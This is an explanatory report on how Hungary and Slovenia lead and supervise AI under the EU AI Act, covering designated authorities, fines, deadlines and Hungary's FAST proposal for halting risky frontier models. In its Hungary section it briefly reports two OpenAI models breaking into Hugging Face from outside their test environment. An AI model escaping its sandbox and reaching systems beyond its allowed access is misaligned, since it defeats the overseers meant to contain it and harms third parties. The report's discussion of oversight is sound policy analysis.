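# Who leads and supervises AI policy in Hungary, Slovenia and Croatia

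## What the EU AI Act requires national governments to appoint

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses and imposes strict duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Chatbots and AI-generated images are subject to lighter duties of disclosure, and most other software is subject to almost none. The rules are the same in all 27 member states, but national authorities enforce most of them, and each government chooses its own authorities. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and concluded that differences in enforcement are now a greater challenge to the single market than differences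 in national rules.

Picking a supervisor is a separate decision from picking someone to lead AI policy. The person who leads policy writes the national strategy, directs public money and represents the country in Brussels, where ministers vote on EU laws and officials sit on the AI Board, through which member states coordinate how they apply the Act. A supervisor inspects AI systems, orders companies to fix them and fines those that refuse. The two jobs can go to different bodies, such as a digital minister and a telecoms regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks national authorities, by June 2026 Hungary had made a minister the supervisor, Slovenia had spread the work over several bodies with its communications regulator as the contact point, and Croatia had appointed nobody.

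### Who checks a hiring tool

According to the National Law Review, Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, includes AI used in employment. A company that makes and sells software for ranking job applicants (the "provider") will therefore have to manage the software's risks, document how it works and run a quality management system. An employer that uses the software (the "deployer") will also have duties.

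The provider of a hiring tool assesses it before it goes on sale, without an outside certifier. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this procedure, called "internal control", applies to every category in Annex III except biometrics. The provider confirms that the quality management system and the technical documentation exist, and that the design, the development process and the plan for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation, as the online guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* explains. The Commission can change this and send hiring tools to outside certifiers, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough certifiers exist.

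The *notifying authority* is the national body that vets, approves and monitors outside certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies. These certifiers assess some biometric systems, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices where product law already requires an outside check. The notifying authority never examines AI systems itself, and the maker of a hiring tool may never deal with it.

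The *market surveillance authority* enforces the rules, mainly once a product is on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can monitor systems remotely, obtain the provider's documents, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. It must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, so an applicant who thinks the ranking was unlawful can complain to it directly. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists the maximum fines: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. Each state sets its own penalty rules within those limits.

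A country may have many market surveillance authorities. The law firm CMS's analysis, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, attributes this to the use of AI in lifts, toys, medical devices and bank services, each of which already has a regulator. A country with several authorities must make one of them the *single point of contact* for the public, the Commission and other member states.

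*Fundamental-rights authorities* are the equality bodies, ombudsmen, data protection authorities and others that enforce EU law on rights such as non-discrimination. If an equality body suspects that the hiring tool marks down women, Article 77 of the Act entitles it to the tool's documents. The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), changed how it gets them in July 2026. The equality body now sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must supply the documents without undue delay and, where necessary, get them from the provider or the employer. Rights bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly, but Article 77 doesn't let them order changes to the tool. The market surveillance authority keeps that power.

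Because of this rerouting, if a state has named its rights bodies but no market surveillance authority, an equality body there has a right to documents under the AI Act but no office to send its request to.

### Independence and resources

Article 70 requires notifying and market surveillance authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and their members to avoid anything incompatible with their duties (as reprinted in RGPD's *Article 70*). A state may give the work to one body or several if it respects those principles.

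Article 70 sets a standard for how officials behave, but it does not clearly require the supervisor to sit outside the government. Governments have interpreted it generously. As of June 2026, for example, Ireland's contact point was the minister for enterprise. EU data protection law is much stricter, since it requires data protection authorities to act with complete independence and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Article 70 does not settle whether a minister whose job includes promoting an industry can police it impartially.

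The Act is stricter about who supervises the most sensitive public uses of AI. Under Article 74(8), the market surveillance authority for high-risk systems in law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. This rule covers software that a police force uses to weigh evidence, but a hiring tool bought by the same force stays with the ordinary authority. A government that puts general AI supervision inside a ministry therefore still needs a separate, independent body for these uses.

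Article 70 also requires states to give their authorities adequate money, staff, technical means and infrastructure, but does not quantify "adequate". Before the August 2025 deadline, Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior official for digital policy, asked member states in writing for a full list of their authorities and the scope of each one's competences.

### Deadlines, and what applies already

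The Digital Omnibus moved the dates for high-risk systems and left most other dates unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026.

| Date | What falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2024 | States list their fundamental-rights authorities |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices begin, as does the duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
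| 2 August 2025 | States name their notifying and market surveillance authorities; duties begin for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban begins on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Each state has at least one regulatory sandbox running, in which developers test AI under supervision |
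| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for Annex III uses, hiring included |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Companies' duties for high-risk AI systems were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The recitals to the Digital Omnibus attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and to governments that missed their deadline for appointing national authorities.

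In December 2026, an inspector has limited grounds for acting against the hiring tool. The tool must not involve a banned practice. If it includes a chatbot that interviews applicants, the chatbot must make clear that they are talking to a machine. The tool's maker and the employers who use it must take some measures to build their staff's understanding of AI, though the Digital Omnibus softened that duty, which no longer requires any particular level of knowledge. The inspector cannot yet fault the company under the AI Act for poor training data or missing documentation, but discrimination and data protection law still apply.

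A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the new date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A vendor that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged could keep selling it to private employers indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

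### What the AI Office supervises instead

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). National supervisors in Hungary, Slovenia and Croatia do not have these powers over model makers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

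The AI Office also supervises some of the systems built on these models. The original Act gave it that power where the same company develops both the model and the system. The Digital Omnibus makes the power exclusive and extends it to cases where two companies in the same group develop them. If a start-up builds its ranking tool on a model licensed from OpenAI, the national authority supervises the start-up. If OpenAI sold a ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office alone would supervise OpenAI. The AI Office also has exclusive supervision of AI that forms part of a very large online platform. An outside employer that uses any of these tools stays under national supervision. National authorities also keep supervising some areas even where one company makes both the model and the system, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

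In these cases, a national supervisor can mostly only complain and assist. It can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a company, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will act. These requests go through the country's single point of contact, so a country without one has no channel for them. The AI Office must notify the national supervisor before it takes a system off that country's market, and may ask the supervisor to carry out inspections on its behalf.

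The AI Office's strength therefore matters, and the evidence so far is mixed. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in July 2026. That month OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Commission has since become more active. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

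### How many states have named their authorities

The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, one week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, most member states were behind schedule in designating their authorities. Existing plans tended to concentrate the notifying role but spread market surveillance across more authorities.

The latest full count, by the Future of Life Institute on 17 June 2026, rates nine states "clear", meaning they have designated both a notifying and a market surveillance authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve are "partial", with a bill pending, an announcement made or only one of the two authorities in place. Six are "unclear": Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Among the clear states, Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland named 15 existing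 bodies as market surveillance authorities. All 27 states have listed their fundamental-rights authorities, from a single ombudsman in Latvia to 20 bodies in Germany.

The Commission's list suggests less progress because it covers only the contact points. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted contact points for eight of the 27 member states in March. An April copy of the European Commission's list also had eight, three of which were still awaiting final adoption nationally. Slovenia was one of those three, even though its law had been in force since November 2025, and Hungary was not listed, so the list probably lags behind national law.

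Even a "clear" rating deserves some caution. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler*, a Danish newspaper report from August 2026, described Denmark as still without a national supervisor. The Future of Life Institute cites the Danish law that named one a year earlier, and that law is better evidence of the designation than the newspaper report. The report's headline concerns a missing route for complaints, and a country may well have a legally designated authority before citizens can use it.

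The number of states classed as clear has probably risen since June. Poland's lower house had passed its AI bill six days before the count, and Greece expected to publish a draft law that month. The Commission may open a formal infringement procedure against states that still have no market surveillance authority, and such a case can reach the EU's Court of Justice.

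## Hungary: AI leadership, supervision and views of risk before and after the 2026 election

Viktor Orbán's government chose Hungary's AI Act authorities in October 2025, about three months late but ahead of most member states. It lost the parliamentary election of April 2026, and Péter Magyar's Tisza party took office in May. The new government inherited the supervisory system, gave a different minister the lead on AI policy, and is much more worried about the technology.

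### From the AI Coalition to a science minister

The government set up the AI Coalition, a forum for companies, universities and public bodies, in 2018, and it helped write the national AI strategy of 2020. *Hungary and AI* (2025), an assessment of 22 of Hungary's strategic goals, found that the reviews due every two years had not happened since 2020. It estimated public investment in AI at €4.65 billion but found open financial data for only half the goals, and three projects accounted for 98% of the documented money. The public therefore could not check whether the state had funded most of the goals as promised. The study also attributed fragmented execution to the reorganisation of ministries. Ministries have just been reorganised again, which could cause the same problem.

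In February 2025 László Palkovics, a former innovation minister, became government commissioner for AI. The official gazette, Magyar Közlöny (2025), published the resolution on the post and its duties on 24 February. Later that year, the law implementing the AI Act made whoever held the post the first president of a new Hungarian AI Council, which was the commissioner's clearest legal role.

Márton Nagy, then economy minister, announced a new strategy at a Budapest conference and warned there that the EU was falling behind its rivals, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Hungary Well-Positioned to Thrive in the Age of AI* (2025). The government approved the strategy in September 2025, Diplomacy & Trade reported, and it runs to 2030. The Council (Magyar Mesterséges Intelligencia Tanács), whose job includes revising the strategy, set out its priorities in its founding declaration (2025).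 They include data centres, a state-owned government cloud, Hungarian-language models, industrial robots and AI teaching in universities. The declaration also aims to make Hungary the region's leading centre for AI development and regulation, but it attaches no figures to any of these goals.

Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, has been the government's main voice on AI since May 2026. Magyar Közlöny's *A Kormány tagjainak feladat- és hatásköréről* (2026), the decree of 13 May that sets out ministers' duties, makes him responsible for information technology, online government services, telecoms, science policy and the space industry, but does not list AI among his duties. He leads on AI in practice, probably because his portfolio covers most of the related areas: research funding, state data and the telecoms council in Brussels, where ministers discuss digital matters.

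The effect of the change of government on the older institutions is less clear. The Budapest law firm Danubia Legal, writing in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), noted on 21 May that the new government had not yet explained its plans for the Council, for the division of supervisory work among its 16 ministries or for the regulatory sandbox. It also described the rollout of the 2025–2030 strategy as uneven, with most sectors still drafting their own versions. The status of Palkovics's post and the Coalition after May 2026 is also uncertain, and either may no longer work as it did under Orbán.

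### The supervisory system of 2025

In a September 2024 resolution, the government planned for a single body under the economy minister to act as notifying authority, market surveillance authority and contact point and to run the sandbox, according to Országgyűlési Könyvtár's *A mesterséges intelligencia rendelet végrehajtása* (2025), a research note from the parliamentary library. Parliament adopted Act LXXV on 21 October 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act LXXV of 2025*. Government Decree 344/2025 then split off the notifying role, assigning it to the National Accreditation Authority, and made the minister responsible for enterprise development both market surveillance authority and single point of contact.

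The bill behind the Act, Miniszterelnökség's *Az Európai Unió mesterséges intelligenciáról szóló rendeletének magyarországi végrehajtásáról* (2025), sets out how a case would run. A rejected job applicant in Budapest who thinks an employer's ranking software broke the rules could complain to the supervisor. The supervisor opens cases only on its own initiative, but a complaint from anyone can prompt it to open one. If the case is about the software alone, the supervisor decides it. If the AI is inside a product that already has a regulator, such as a lift, that regulator joins the case as an expert. A lift inspector who needs to know whether a lift's AI complies with the AI Act must in turn get the supervisor's opinion before deciding. The supervisor can declare the use unlawful, call on the company to stop and fine it up to the EU maximum.

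The exception is finance, where the central bank, the Magyar Nemzeti Bank, supervises high-risk AI that financial firms use directly in providing their services. It would therefore check a bank's credit-scoring system, while the minister would supervise the same bank's hiring tool.

The bill has no similar exception for AI systems used by the police, border control or the courts, for which the AI Act requires an independent supervisor. It gives Hungary's data protection authority a seat on the AI Council but not the job of supervising these systems. Unless another rule assigns that job to a different body, the minister's general powers cover these systems, which EU law does not allow.

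CMS points out that Hungarian enforcement also covers AI providers based abroad that sold their system elsewhere, if the system's output is used in Hungary.

The sandbox provisions were set to start later, on 2 August 2026. The EU's deadline is now a year after that, so a delay in Hungary would not yet breach EU law. Danubia Legal found no working sandbox in May.

### The AI Council

The Council advises but cannot decide cases. Under the Miniszterelnökség bill, its members include people from the media, competition, data protection and tax authorities, the central bank, the two AI Act authorities, the academies of science and arts, the main research network and the universities. It drafts guidance on the AI Act, comments on government proposals when the prime minister asks, and can require the authorities to give it information. It has no staff of its own and relies on the market surveillance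 authority for administration.

The Council held its first meeting on 15 December 2025 at the Ministry of Energy, according to the Hungarian Rectors' Conference's *The Hungarian Artificial Intelligence Council has been established*. Members unanimously adopted a 38-point declaration, which Palkovics signed as president. They promised to write an ethics code, publish an annual report and include the AI Coalition's experts in the working groups. The ethics code, the most concrete promise for the first year, had not appeared by May 2026. *Implementation of the EU AI Act in Hungary* (2026), a legal study, found a similar gap across the system. Hungary had made good progress on authorities and infrastructure but lagged behind on ethics and organisational culture, which the study considered a security risk for critical infrastructure and public services.

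Palkovics's presidency was tied to the length of the commissioner's appointment. After that, the prime minister appoints a president for five years, on the proposal of the minister for enterprise development and the minister for information technology. Tanács is now the minister for information technology and therefore has a say in choosing the next president.

### Who the supervisor is now

Decree 344/2025 makes whichever minister is responsible for enterprise development the supervisor under the AI Act. Under Orbán, that was the economy minister, Nagy. The May 2026 text in Magyar Közlöny does not list enterprise development among the duties of Tanács, the minister who speaks for Hungary on AI risk, so a different minister enforces the AI Act unless a later decree has combined the two roles. It is unclear who the supervisor is now, and an AI company with a Hungarian product would do well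 to confirm the addressee before sending anything important.

### Can a minister who promotes business police AI?

Hungary's choice is a difficult case for the AI Act's impartiality rule because the minister who decides on fines is also responsible for enterprise development, which means helping companies grow. If a start-up wins a grant from the ministry and then sells a hiring tool that breaks the rules, the minister must decide whether to fine a company the ministry has supported. Even a minister who decides honestly will have trouble convincing the start-up's competitors that the decision was impartial.

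The Miniszterelnökség bill concentrates the roles further by having the same minister write the sandbox's detailed rules and carry the Council's proposals to the cabinet. The bill gave the minister and the market surveillance authority separate seats on the Council, but the decree then made them the same body. The drafters evidently saw the danger of mixing enforcement with policy, since the bill tells the Council to keep its work on interpreting the law separate from its work on general policy. It doesn't require the same separation inside the ministry, where it would matter most.

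The government argued for one supervisor with a say in every sector's cases because AI is used in every sector and, in 2025, nobody had experience of enforcing a law like the AI Act. If each sector's regulator interpreted the law separately, companies would face different versions of the same rule. The government also argued that AI affects the whole country's competitiveness, so the supervisor should encourage lawful use as well as punish breaches. In addition, a small country has few AI specialists, and a ministry can start work without waiting for parliament to create and fund a new agency.

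Most of this supports having a single supervisor, but not making that supervisor a minister. An independent regulator could have interpreted the rules just as uniformly, and Slovenia chose an existing one as its contact point.

The central bank is a partial comparison for the ministry. According to Chambers, it issued a recommendation on AI in December 2025 that has applied since 1 April 2026. Banks and insurers had to submit an AI plan by 30 June, put an officer with real authority in charge of AI, tell customers when AI plays a part in a decision about them and offer a human review. Danubia Legal treats finance as an exception to Hungary's generally slow progress on AI regulation. This is weak evidence for using an established, independent supervisor, because the central bank had published guidance on digital technology since 2021 and already knew the firms, while the minister started from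 nothing in a field where most high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027. The ministry's impartiality won't be properly tested until it has to fine a Hungarian company that the government likes.

### Palkovics and Tanács on risk

Palkovics is credited with saying that today's AI will not become self-aware by accident and that fear of it comes largely from ignorance. The remark has no firm date or occasion, so the declaration Palkovics signed is a safer source. In that declaration, the Magyar Mesterséges Intelligencia Tanács treated public acceptance as a condition for the spread of AI and called for better information, dialogue and trust. It also listed jobs, the protection of children and vulnerable groups, and keeping humans in control as questions for continued study.

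At its best, this position is reasonable. Engineers build AI systems for particular purposes, and spam filters and translation tools are not becoming conscious. People who picture a film robot may reject software that finds tumours earlier, and may overlook more ordinary harms that already exist, such as a ranking tool that marks down women. Hungary also had practical reasons to worry more about falling behind than about machines with minds of their own.

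However, the argument about self-awareness does not address the worry about losing control, which concerns what a system does and whether people can notice and stop it in time. A system with a goal, enough skill and access to a network can cause damage without being conscious. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people could see that something had gone wrong without knowing whether the models were conscious. A defender of Palkovics could point to the words "by accident" and reply that engineers can design the danger out. That is a better argument, but it is about engineering rather than self-awareness, and the break-in counts against it.

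The claim about ignorance has a similar weakness, because some of the most worried people run the companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in late November 2026 that called for better risk management and for independent outside experts in development and testing. Company leaders may have self-interested reasons to describe their products as powerful, but ignorance of how the products work is unlikely to be the reason.

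Tanács cited that essay in Brussels on 1 December 2026, on the way into a meeting of EU telecoms ministers. Tanács told the Hungarian news agency MTI that AI could bring great benefits but could also pose serious risks to humanity, and that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough (Bede 2026, on the news site 444). The case against relying on voluntary commitments is strong, because only a government can bind all the competitors at once. A company that promises to pause can drop the promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and outsiders can't check a promise about a model they have never seen.

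Tanács has been vaguer about what the serious risks are. At the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in early October, the minister said he wanted politics to support innovation while keeping human decisions, safety and responsibility central, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Az AI fejlődése új lehetőségeket, de új felelősséget is jelent* (2026). A week later, after OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced with an unreleased model, he wrote in a post, reported in Ancsy's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), that AI was forcing a rethink of the human role in science and the economy, and that Hungary should help to shape the change. In these statements he conveys how fast the technology is moving but doesn't explain how a model would come to threaten humanity. A government that wants the power to stop such a model will have to explain this.

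Attitudes towards Brussels have also changed. In December 2025 the Council warned against any EU amendment that took powers away from national supervisors without good reason. The Digital Omnibus moved some supervision to the AI Office, but it also delayed the high-risk duties, much as the Council had wanted. *Elfogadták az uniós MI-szabályozás első módosítását* (Oláh, 2026) reports that Tanács welcomed the amendment in July 2026. Tanács has since asked for far more power at EU level.

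### FAST: experts who could stop a model

In October 2026 Hungary published an informal discussion paper meant to start an international conversation about regulating AI. One of its proposals is a Frontier AI Safety Team, or FAST, for the most advanced systems. As Bede relays it, the scheme would work like this:

1. Experts from the EU would form the team.
2. They would join a company's work while it was still developing and testing a model.
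3. They would assess the model's risks.
4. If necessary they could intervene, and even slow or stop the development of a model that they judged too risky.

FAST's main novelty is that it would cover the period before a model goes on the market. The AI Office can restrict a model's sale in the EU, but the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before that point. A dangerous model can already do harm during this period if it is stolen, is used inside the company or gets out of a test environment.

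The published account of FAST gives no threshold for stopping a model and doesn't specify who would appoint the experts, whether a company could appeal or how long a halt could last. These details would determine whether FAST was a safety inspectorate or only an advisory panel. The AI Act already has a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and an advisory version of FAST would add little to it.

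A strong version would need new law, most obviously an amendment to the AI Act, which would require a Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments. Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has also limited how much discretion the EU can give to bodies that its treaties do not establish. A team of experts free to stop a company's research would probably exceed that limit. A safer design would have FAST investigate and recommend, and the Commission decide.

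Geography is a bigger obstacle than either, because the leading models come from the United States and China. The EU can keep a product off its market, but it can't send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco without the company's or Washington's consent. A company ordered to stop training could give up European sales and continue. This is presumably why Tanács pairs FAST with a call for the EU to initiate an international agreement, which looks like the more important half of the plan.

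Other governments are moving in the same direction, though none of these steps amounts to support for FAST itself. On 16 September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that she would invite the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could support industry efforts to "pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She was calling for a slowdown, but one that relies on the companies' own efforts, which Tanács considers insufficient. Within a week the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission went further and called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On the day that Tanács spoke in Brussels, EU ministers called for a global pact on AI safety, and France's minister argued that Europe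 had a strong part to play in shaping the rules (BriefTea, *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*). Hungary's proposal stands out because it includes a power to halt a model in development.

Staffing would be a problem even with full political support. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. FAST would need people with the same rare skills, for several companies at once and for months at a time. It would compete for them with the AI Office and the laboratories, which pay much better.

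### €500 million for computing power

While calling for a slowdown in the most advanced models, Hungary is also paying for more computing power. In July 2026 Tanács announced that Hungary would put €500 million into the EU's AI Gigafactory programme, which is to build seven large computing centres for AI. According to Népszava's *Félmilliárd euróval lép pályára Magyarország az AI-versenyben* (2026), the state will invest €125 million and a long-term loan on favourable terms will cover the rest. Hungary is taking part through a consortium led by Poland, and Hungarian researchers, companies and public offices are to share the capacity.

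Levente Szabados, a data scientist at the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, told the paper that the investment was positive and necessary, and took some confidence from Tanács's professional background. But he said Hungary's power grid could hardly power such a centre on its own, which is one reason for joining Poland. He added that earlier European supercomputers were commercially out of date by the time they were finished, and that current AI development doesn't run on Komondor, Hungary's own supercomputer. He said users would probably have to take turns on the new machine, and that owning hardware doesn't guarantee good products or good public services.

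The spending and FAST are compatible in principle. FAST was not meant to stop a hospital group from training a diagnostic model on shared computers, and a government with no computing power of its own will struggle to test anyone else's models. But the government also wants AI development to move quickly. In Dublin on 12 November, Prime Minister Magyar complained that the EU was well behind in AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Magyar v Dubline* (2026). He had discussed AI in a cabinet committee in Budapest the day before. If the Polish-led centre ever trained a model close to the frontier, Hungary would be asking for inspectors with the power to shut down a project it partly owned.

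## Slovenia: five supervisors coordinated by the communications regulator

Slovenia has kept AI supervision further from its ministers than Hungary has. Its 2025 implementing act divides the work among five existing regulators, and the telecoms regulator, the Agency for Communication Networks and Services (AKOS), coordinates them. Political leadership has been much less stable, as four people have held the digital portfolio since mid-2024 and the digital ministry ceased to exist in 2026.

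### From a digital ministry to the interior ministry

Emilija Stojmenova Duh took over the digital portfolio on 2 June 2022 and promised to build on the work of her predecessor, Mark Boris Andrijanič, according to the Government Office for Digital Transformation's *Dr Emilija Stojmenova Duh takes over as the new Minister for Digitalization* (2022). Prime Minister Robert Golob's government then turned the office into a full ministry.

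She resigned in late September 2024 after an ethics breach unrelated to AI. The Slovenia Times' *Ksenija Klampfer appointed digital transformation minister* attributes the resignation to criticism of an opaque €6.5 million purchase of 13,000 laptops and a scandal over the unlawful use of blue emergency lights on her government car in Austria. Golob announced that the finance minister, Klemen Boštjančič, would fill in temporarily, according to the Government of Slovenia's *I am confident that the new ministers will do an excellent job* (2024). Ksenija Klampfer, until then the ministry's secretary general, became minister on 17 December 2024 and was in office when parliament passed the AI implementing act.

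The 2026 election changed both the minister and the ministry. Golob's party won the most votes in March but could not form a majority, and parliament approved a government under Janez Janša on 4 June (Newsday, 2026). Parliament had already voted on 29 April to merge the interior, digital and public administration ministries, according to the EU's asylum agency, EUAA. Franci Matoz took over the merged ministry in June. His remarks at the handover were about the police, motorway safety and services to citizens (Government of Slovenia, *Franci Matoz has taken office as the new Minister of the Interior*, 2026).

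The ministry denied that the merger had downgraded digital policy. It told Urumović (2026, *Digitalizacija med prioritetami vlade, a brez samostojnega resorja*) that AI remained among its priorities, that the merger would connect digital projects better with the rest of the administration, and that it was preparing an action plan for 2027 and 2028. The technology association of the Chamber of Commerce (GZS) wanted a government office for digital policy and AI with a direct line to the prime minister, but the ministry replied that it was not considering any new structures. The association's worry seems reasonable, since a minister who also runs the police will have many matters more urgent than AI policy.

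Slovenia funds AI through a national programme. The first, adopted in 2021, provided for about €110 million of public spending up to 2025 on research, training, infrastructure and AI use in fields such as health, industry, language technology and public administration. Golob's government put a draft successor, running to 2030, out for consultation in November 2025. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Slovenia*, an action plan was to follow once the consultation closed at the end of the year. Most decisions about carrying out the new programme therefore probably fell to the new government.

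### IRCAI

The International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) is also in Ljubljana, at the Jožef Stefan Institute. UNESCO's member states approved the centre in 2019. It opened in 2021 with John Shawe-Taylor, a computer scientist at University College London, as its director. IRCAI works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of UNESCO, and it relies mainly on Slovenian public money and project grants.

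IRCAI does research, advises governments and international bodies, and publishes lists of AI projects that serve the UN's development goals. The centre has no supervisory power, so it cannot demand a company's documents, order changes or impose a fine. A job applicant with a complaint about software that ranks candidates would get no remedy there.

### The implementing act

The official gazette, Uradni list (2025), published the act on 6 November 2025 under the abbreviation ZIUDHPUI. The act names five market surveillance authorities and makes AKOS the single point of contact.

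| Authority | What it supervises |
|---|---|
| AKOS | AI in regulated products such as toys, lifts and medical devices; critical infrastructure; employment; eligibility for public benefits; emergency calls; transparency duties |
| Information Commissioner | Banned practices; biometrics; education; law enforcement; migration and border control; justice and democratic processes |
| Bank of Slovenia | Credit scoring by banks |
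| Insurance Supervision Agency | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Market Inspectorate | Credit scoring by the non-bank lenders it already supervises |

A sixth body, the information-society inspectorate, checks whether organisations build their staff's understanding of AI, although the act does not count it as a market surveillance authority. It also enforces a Slovenian rule requiring public bodies to publish what an AI system is for, broadly how it works and how people can challenge its decisions, at the latest when they introduce the system. The rule exempts policing, defence, national security, migration and border control.

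The act designates five notifying authorities. The ministry responsible for the market covers most products, while the infrastructure ministry covers cable cars and the health ministry covers toys. The medicines agency, JAZMP, covers medical devices, and the ministry responsible for the information society covers biometric systems. The national accreditation service assesses and monitors the certifiers for all five. AKOS's *Supervision of AI systems* leaves JAZMP off its list, while the law firm Morrison Foerster lists all five authorities but still includes the abolished digital ministry.

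AKOS may not seek or accept instructions from other state bodies when it supervises AI, and companies can challenge its decisions only in court. This is a much more convincing way to meet the AI Act's impartiality rule than Hungary's choice of a minister. Slovenia also has its data protection authority, the Information Commissioner, supervise AI systems used in policing, border control and the courts, as EU law allows. The Hungarian bill did not assign this task to any authority.

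The merger of ministries has weakened the separation somewhat. The act dates from a time when a digital ministry with no police force did this work. It gives several tasks to the minister or ministry responsible for the information society, and these appear to have passed to Matoz with the rest of the digital portfolio. The minister authorises the AKOS employees who carry out inspections, although they then decide cases independently. The ministry that runs the police also now approves the outside certifiers of biometric systems such as face recognition, which the police might want to buy. EU law reduces this conflict, because the Information Commissioner takes the certifier's place when the police themselves will use the system.

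### A hiring tool and a credit score

Suppose a company in Ljubljana sells software that ranks job applicants, and a rejected applicant suspects that it scores women lower. AKOS would handle the case, because employment is one of the areas it supervises. It would make the decision itself, but it would first have to consult the inspectorate for the field, presumably the labour inspectorate, and the Information Commissioner, since the software processes personal data.

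Other authorities could also become involved. If the same software read applicants' emotions from a video interview, that might be a banned practice, and the Information Commissioner would handle that part of the case. If the employer had done nothing to teach its recruiters about AI, the information-society inspectorate would handle that part. An inspector who finds a breach in another authority's area must report it to that authority, so the applicant should not lose the case by writing to the wrong office. If the provider is based in another country, AKOS forwards the complaint to the coordinating authority there.

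The Bank of Slovenia checks credit-scoring systems used by banks, and it too must consult the Information Commissioner. The Market Inspectorate checks those used by other lenders, so the two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same software. The act also leaves it unclear who would check a software company's scoring tool before any lender had started using it, since the Bank of Slovenia can act only if a bank is involved and the Market Inspectorate only if a lender is using the tool.

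### Fines

The fine for an ordinary breach is €25,000 to €250,000 for a company, or €100,000 to €450,000 for a large one. The responsible manager can also be fined, usually €2,500 to €10,000. The EU's much higher maximums apply only if the breach is "particularly serious".

The business lobby asked for tougher fines. GZS's *Pripombe k osnutku Zakona o izvajanju Uredbe (EU) o določitvi harmoniziranih pravil* (2025), the chamber's comments on the draft act, put the ordinary maximum at only about 1% of what the AI Act provides for. The drafters had taken their limits from Slovenia's general law on minor offences, which had last set them in 2008. GZS argued that fines this low would not deter anyone and might not cover the cost of an investigation. It also thought the test for a serious breach would be hard to apply, because harm to people's rights often has no obvious monetary value. In the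 case of the hiring tool, for example, it would be hard to put a figure on the harm to a thousand women who missed an interview.

Parliament kept both levels of fine but seems to have loosened the test for a serious breach. According to GZS, the draft treated a breach as serious only if it resulted in large damage or gain and was also committed intentionally or for profit. Under the final act either condition is enough, so a company that deliberately breaks the rules can face the highest fines even if nobody can calculate the damage.

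The act still fines companies that fail to take measures towards a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff, although the Digital Omnibus has since dropped that standard.

### The first year of supervision

CMS thought it was too early to tell how active each authority would be. AKOS can so far enforce little beyond the transparency duties, because most of the items on its list are high-risk systems, and the duties for those have not yet begun. The Information Commissioner is already responsible for enforcing the bans on prohibited practices. The authorities must publish their final decisions and penalties online for three years, normally with the offender's name, so the first cases should be easy to find.

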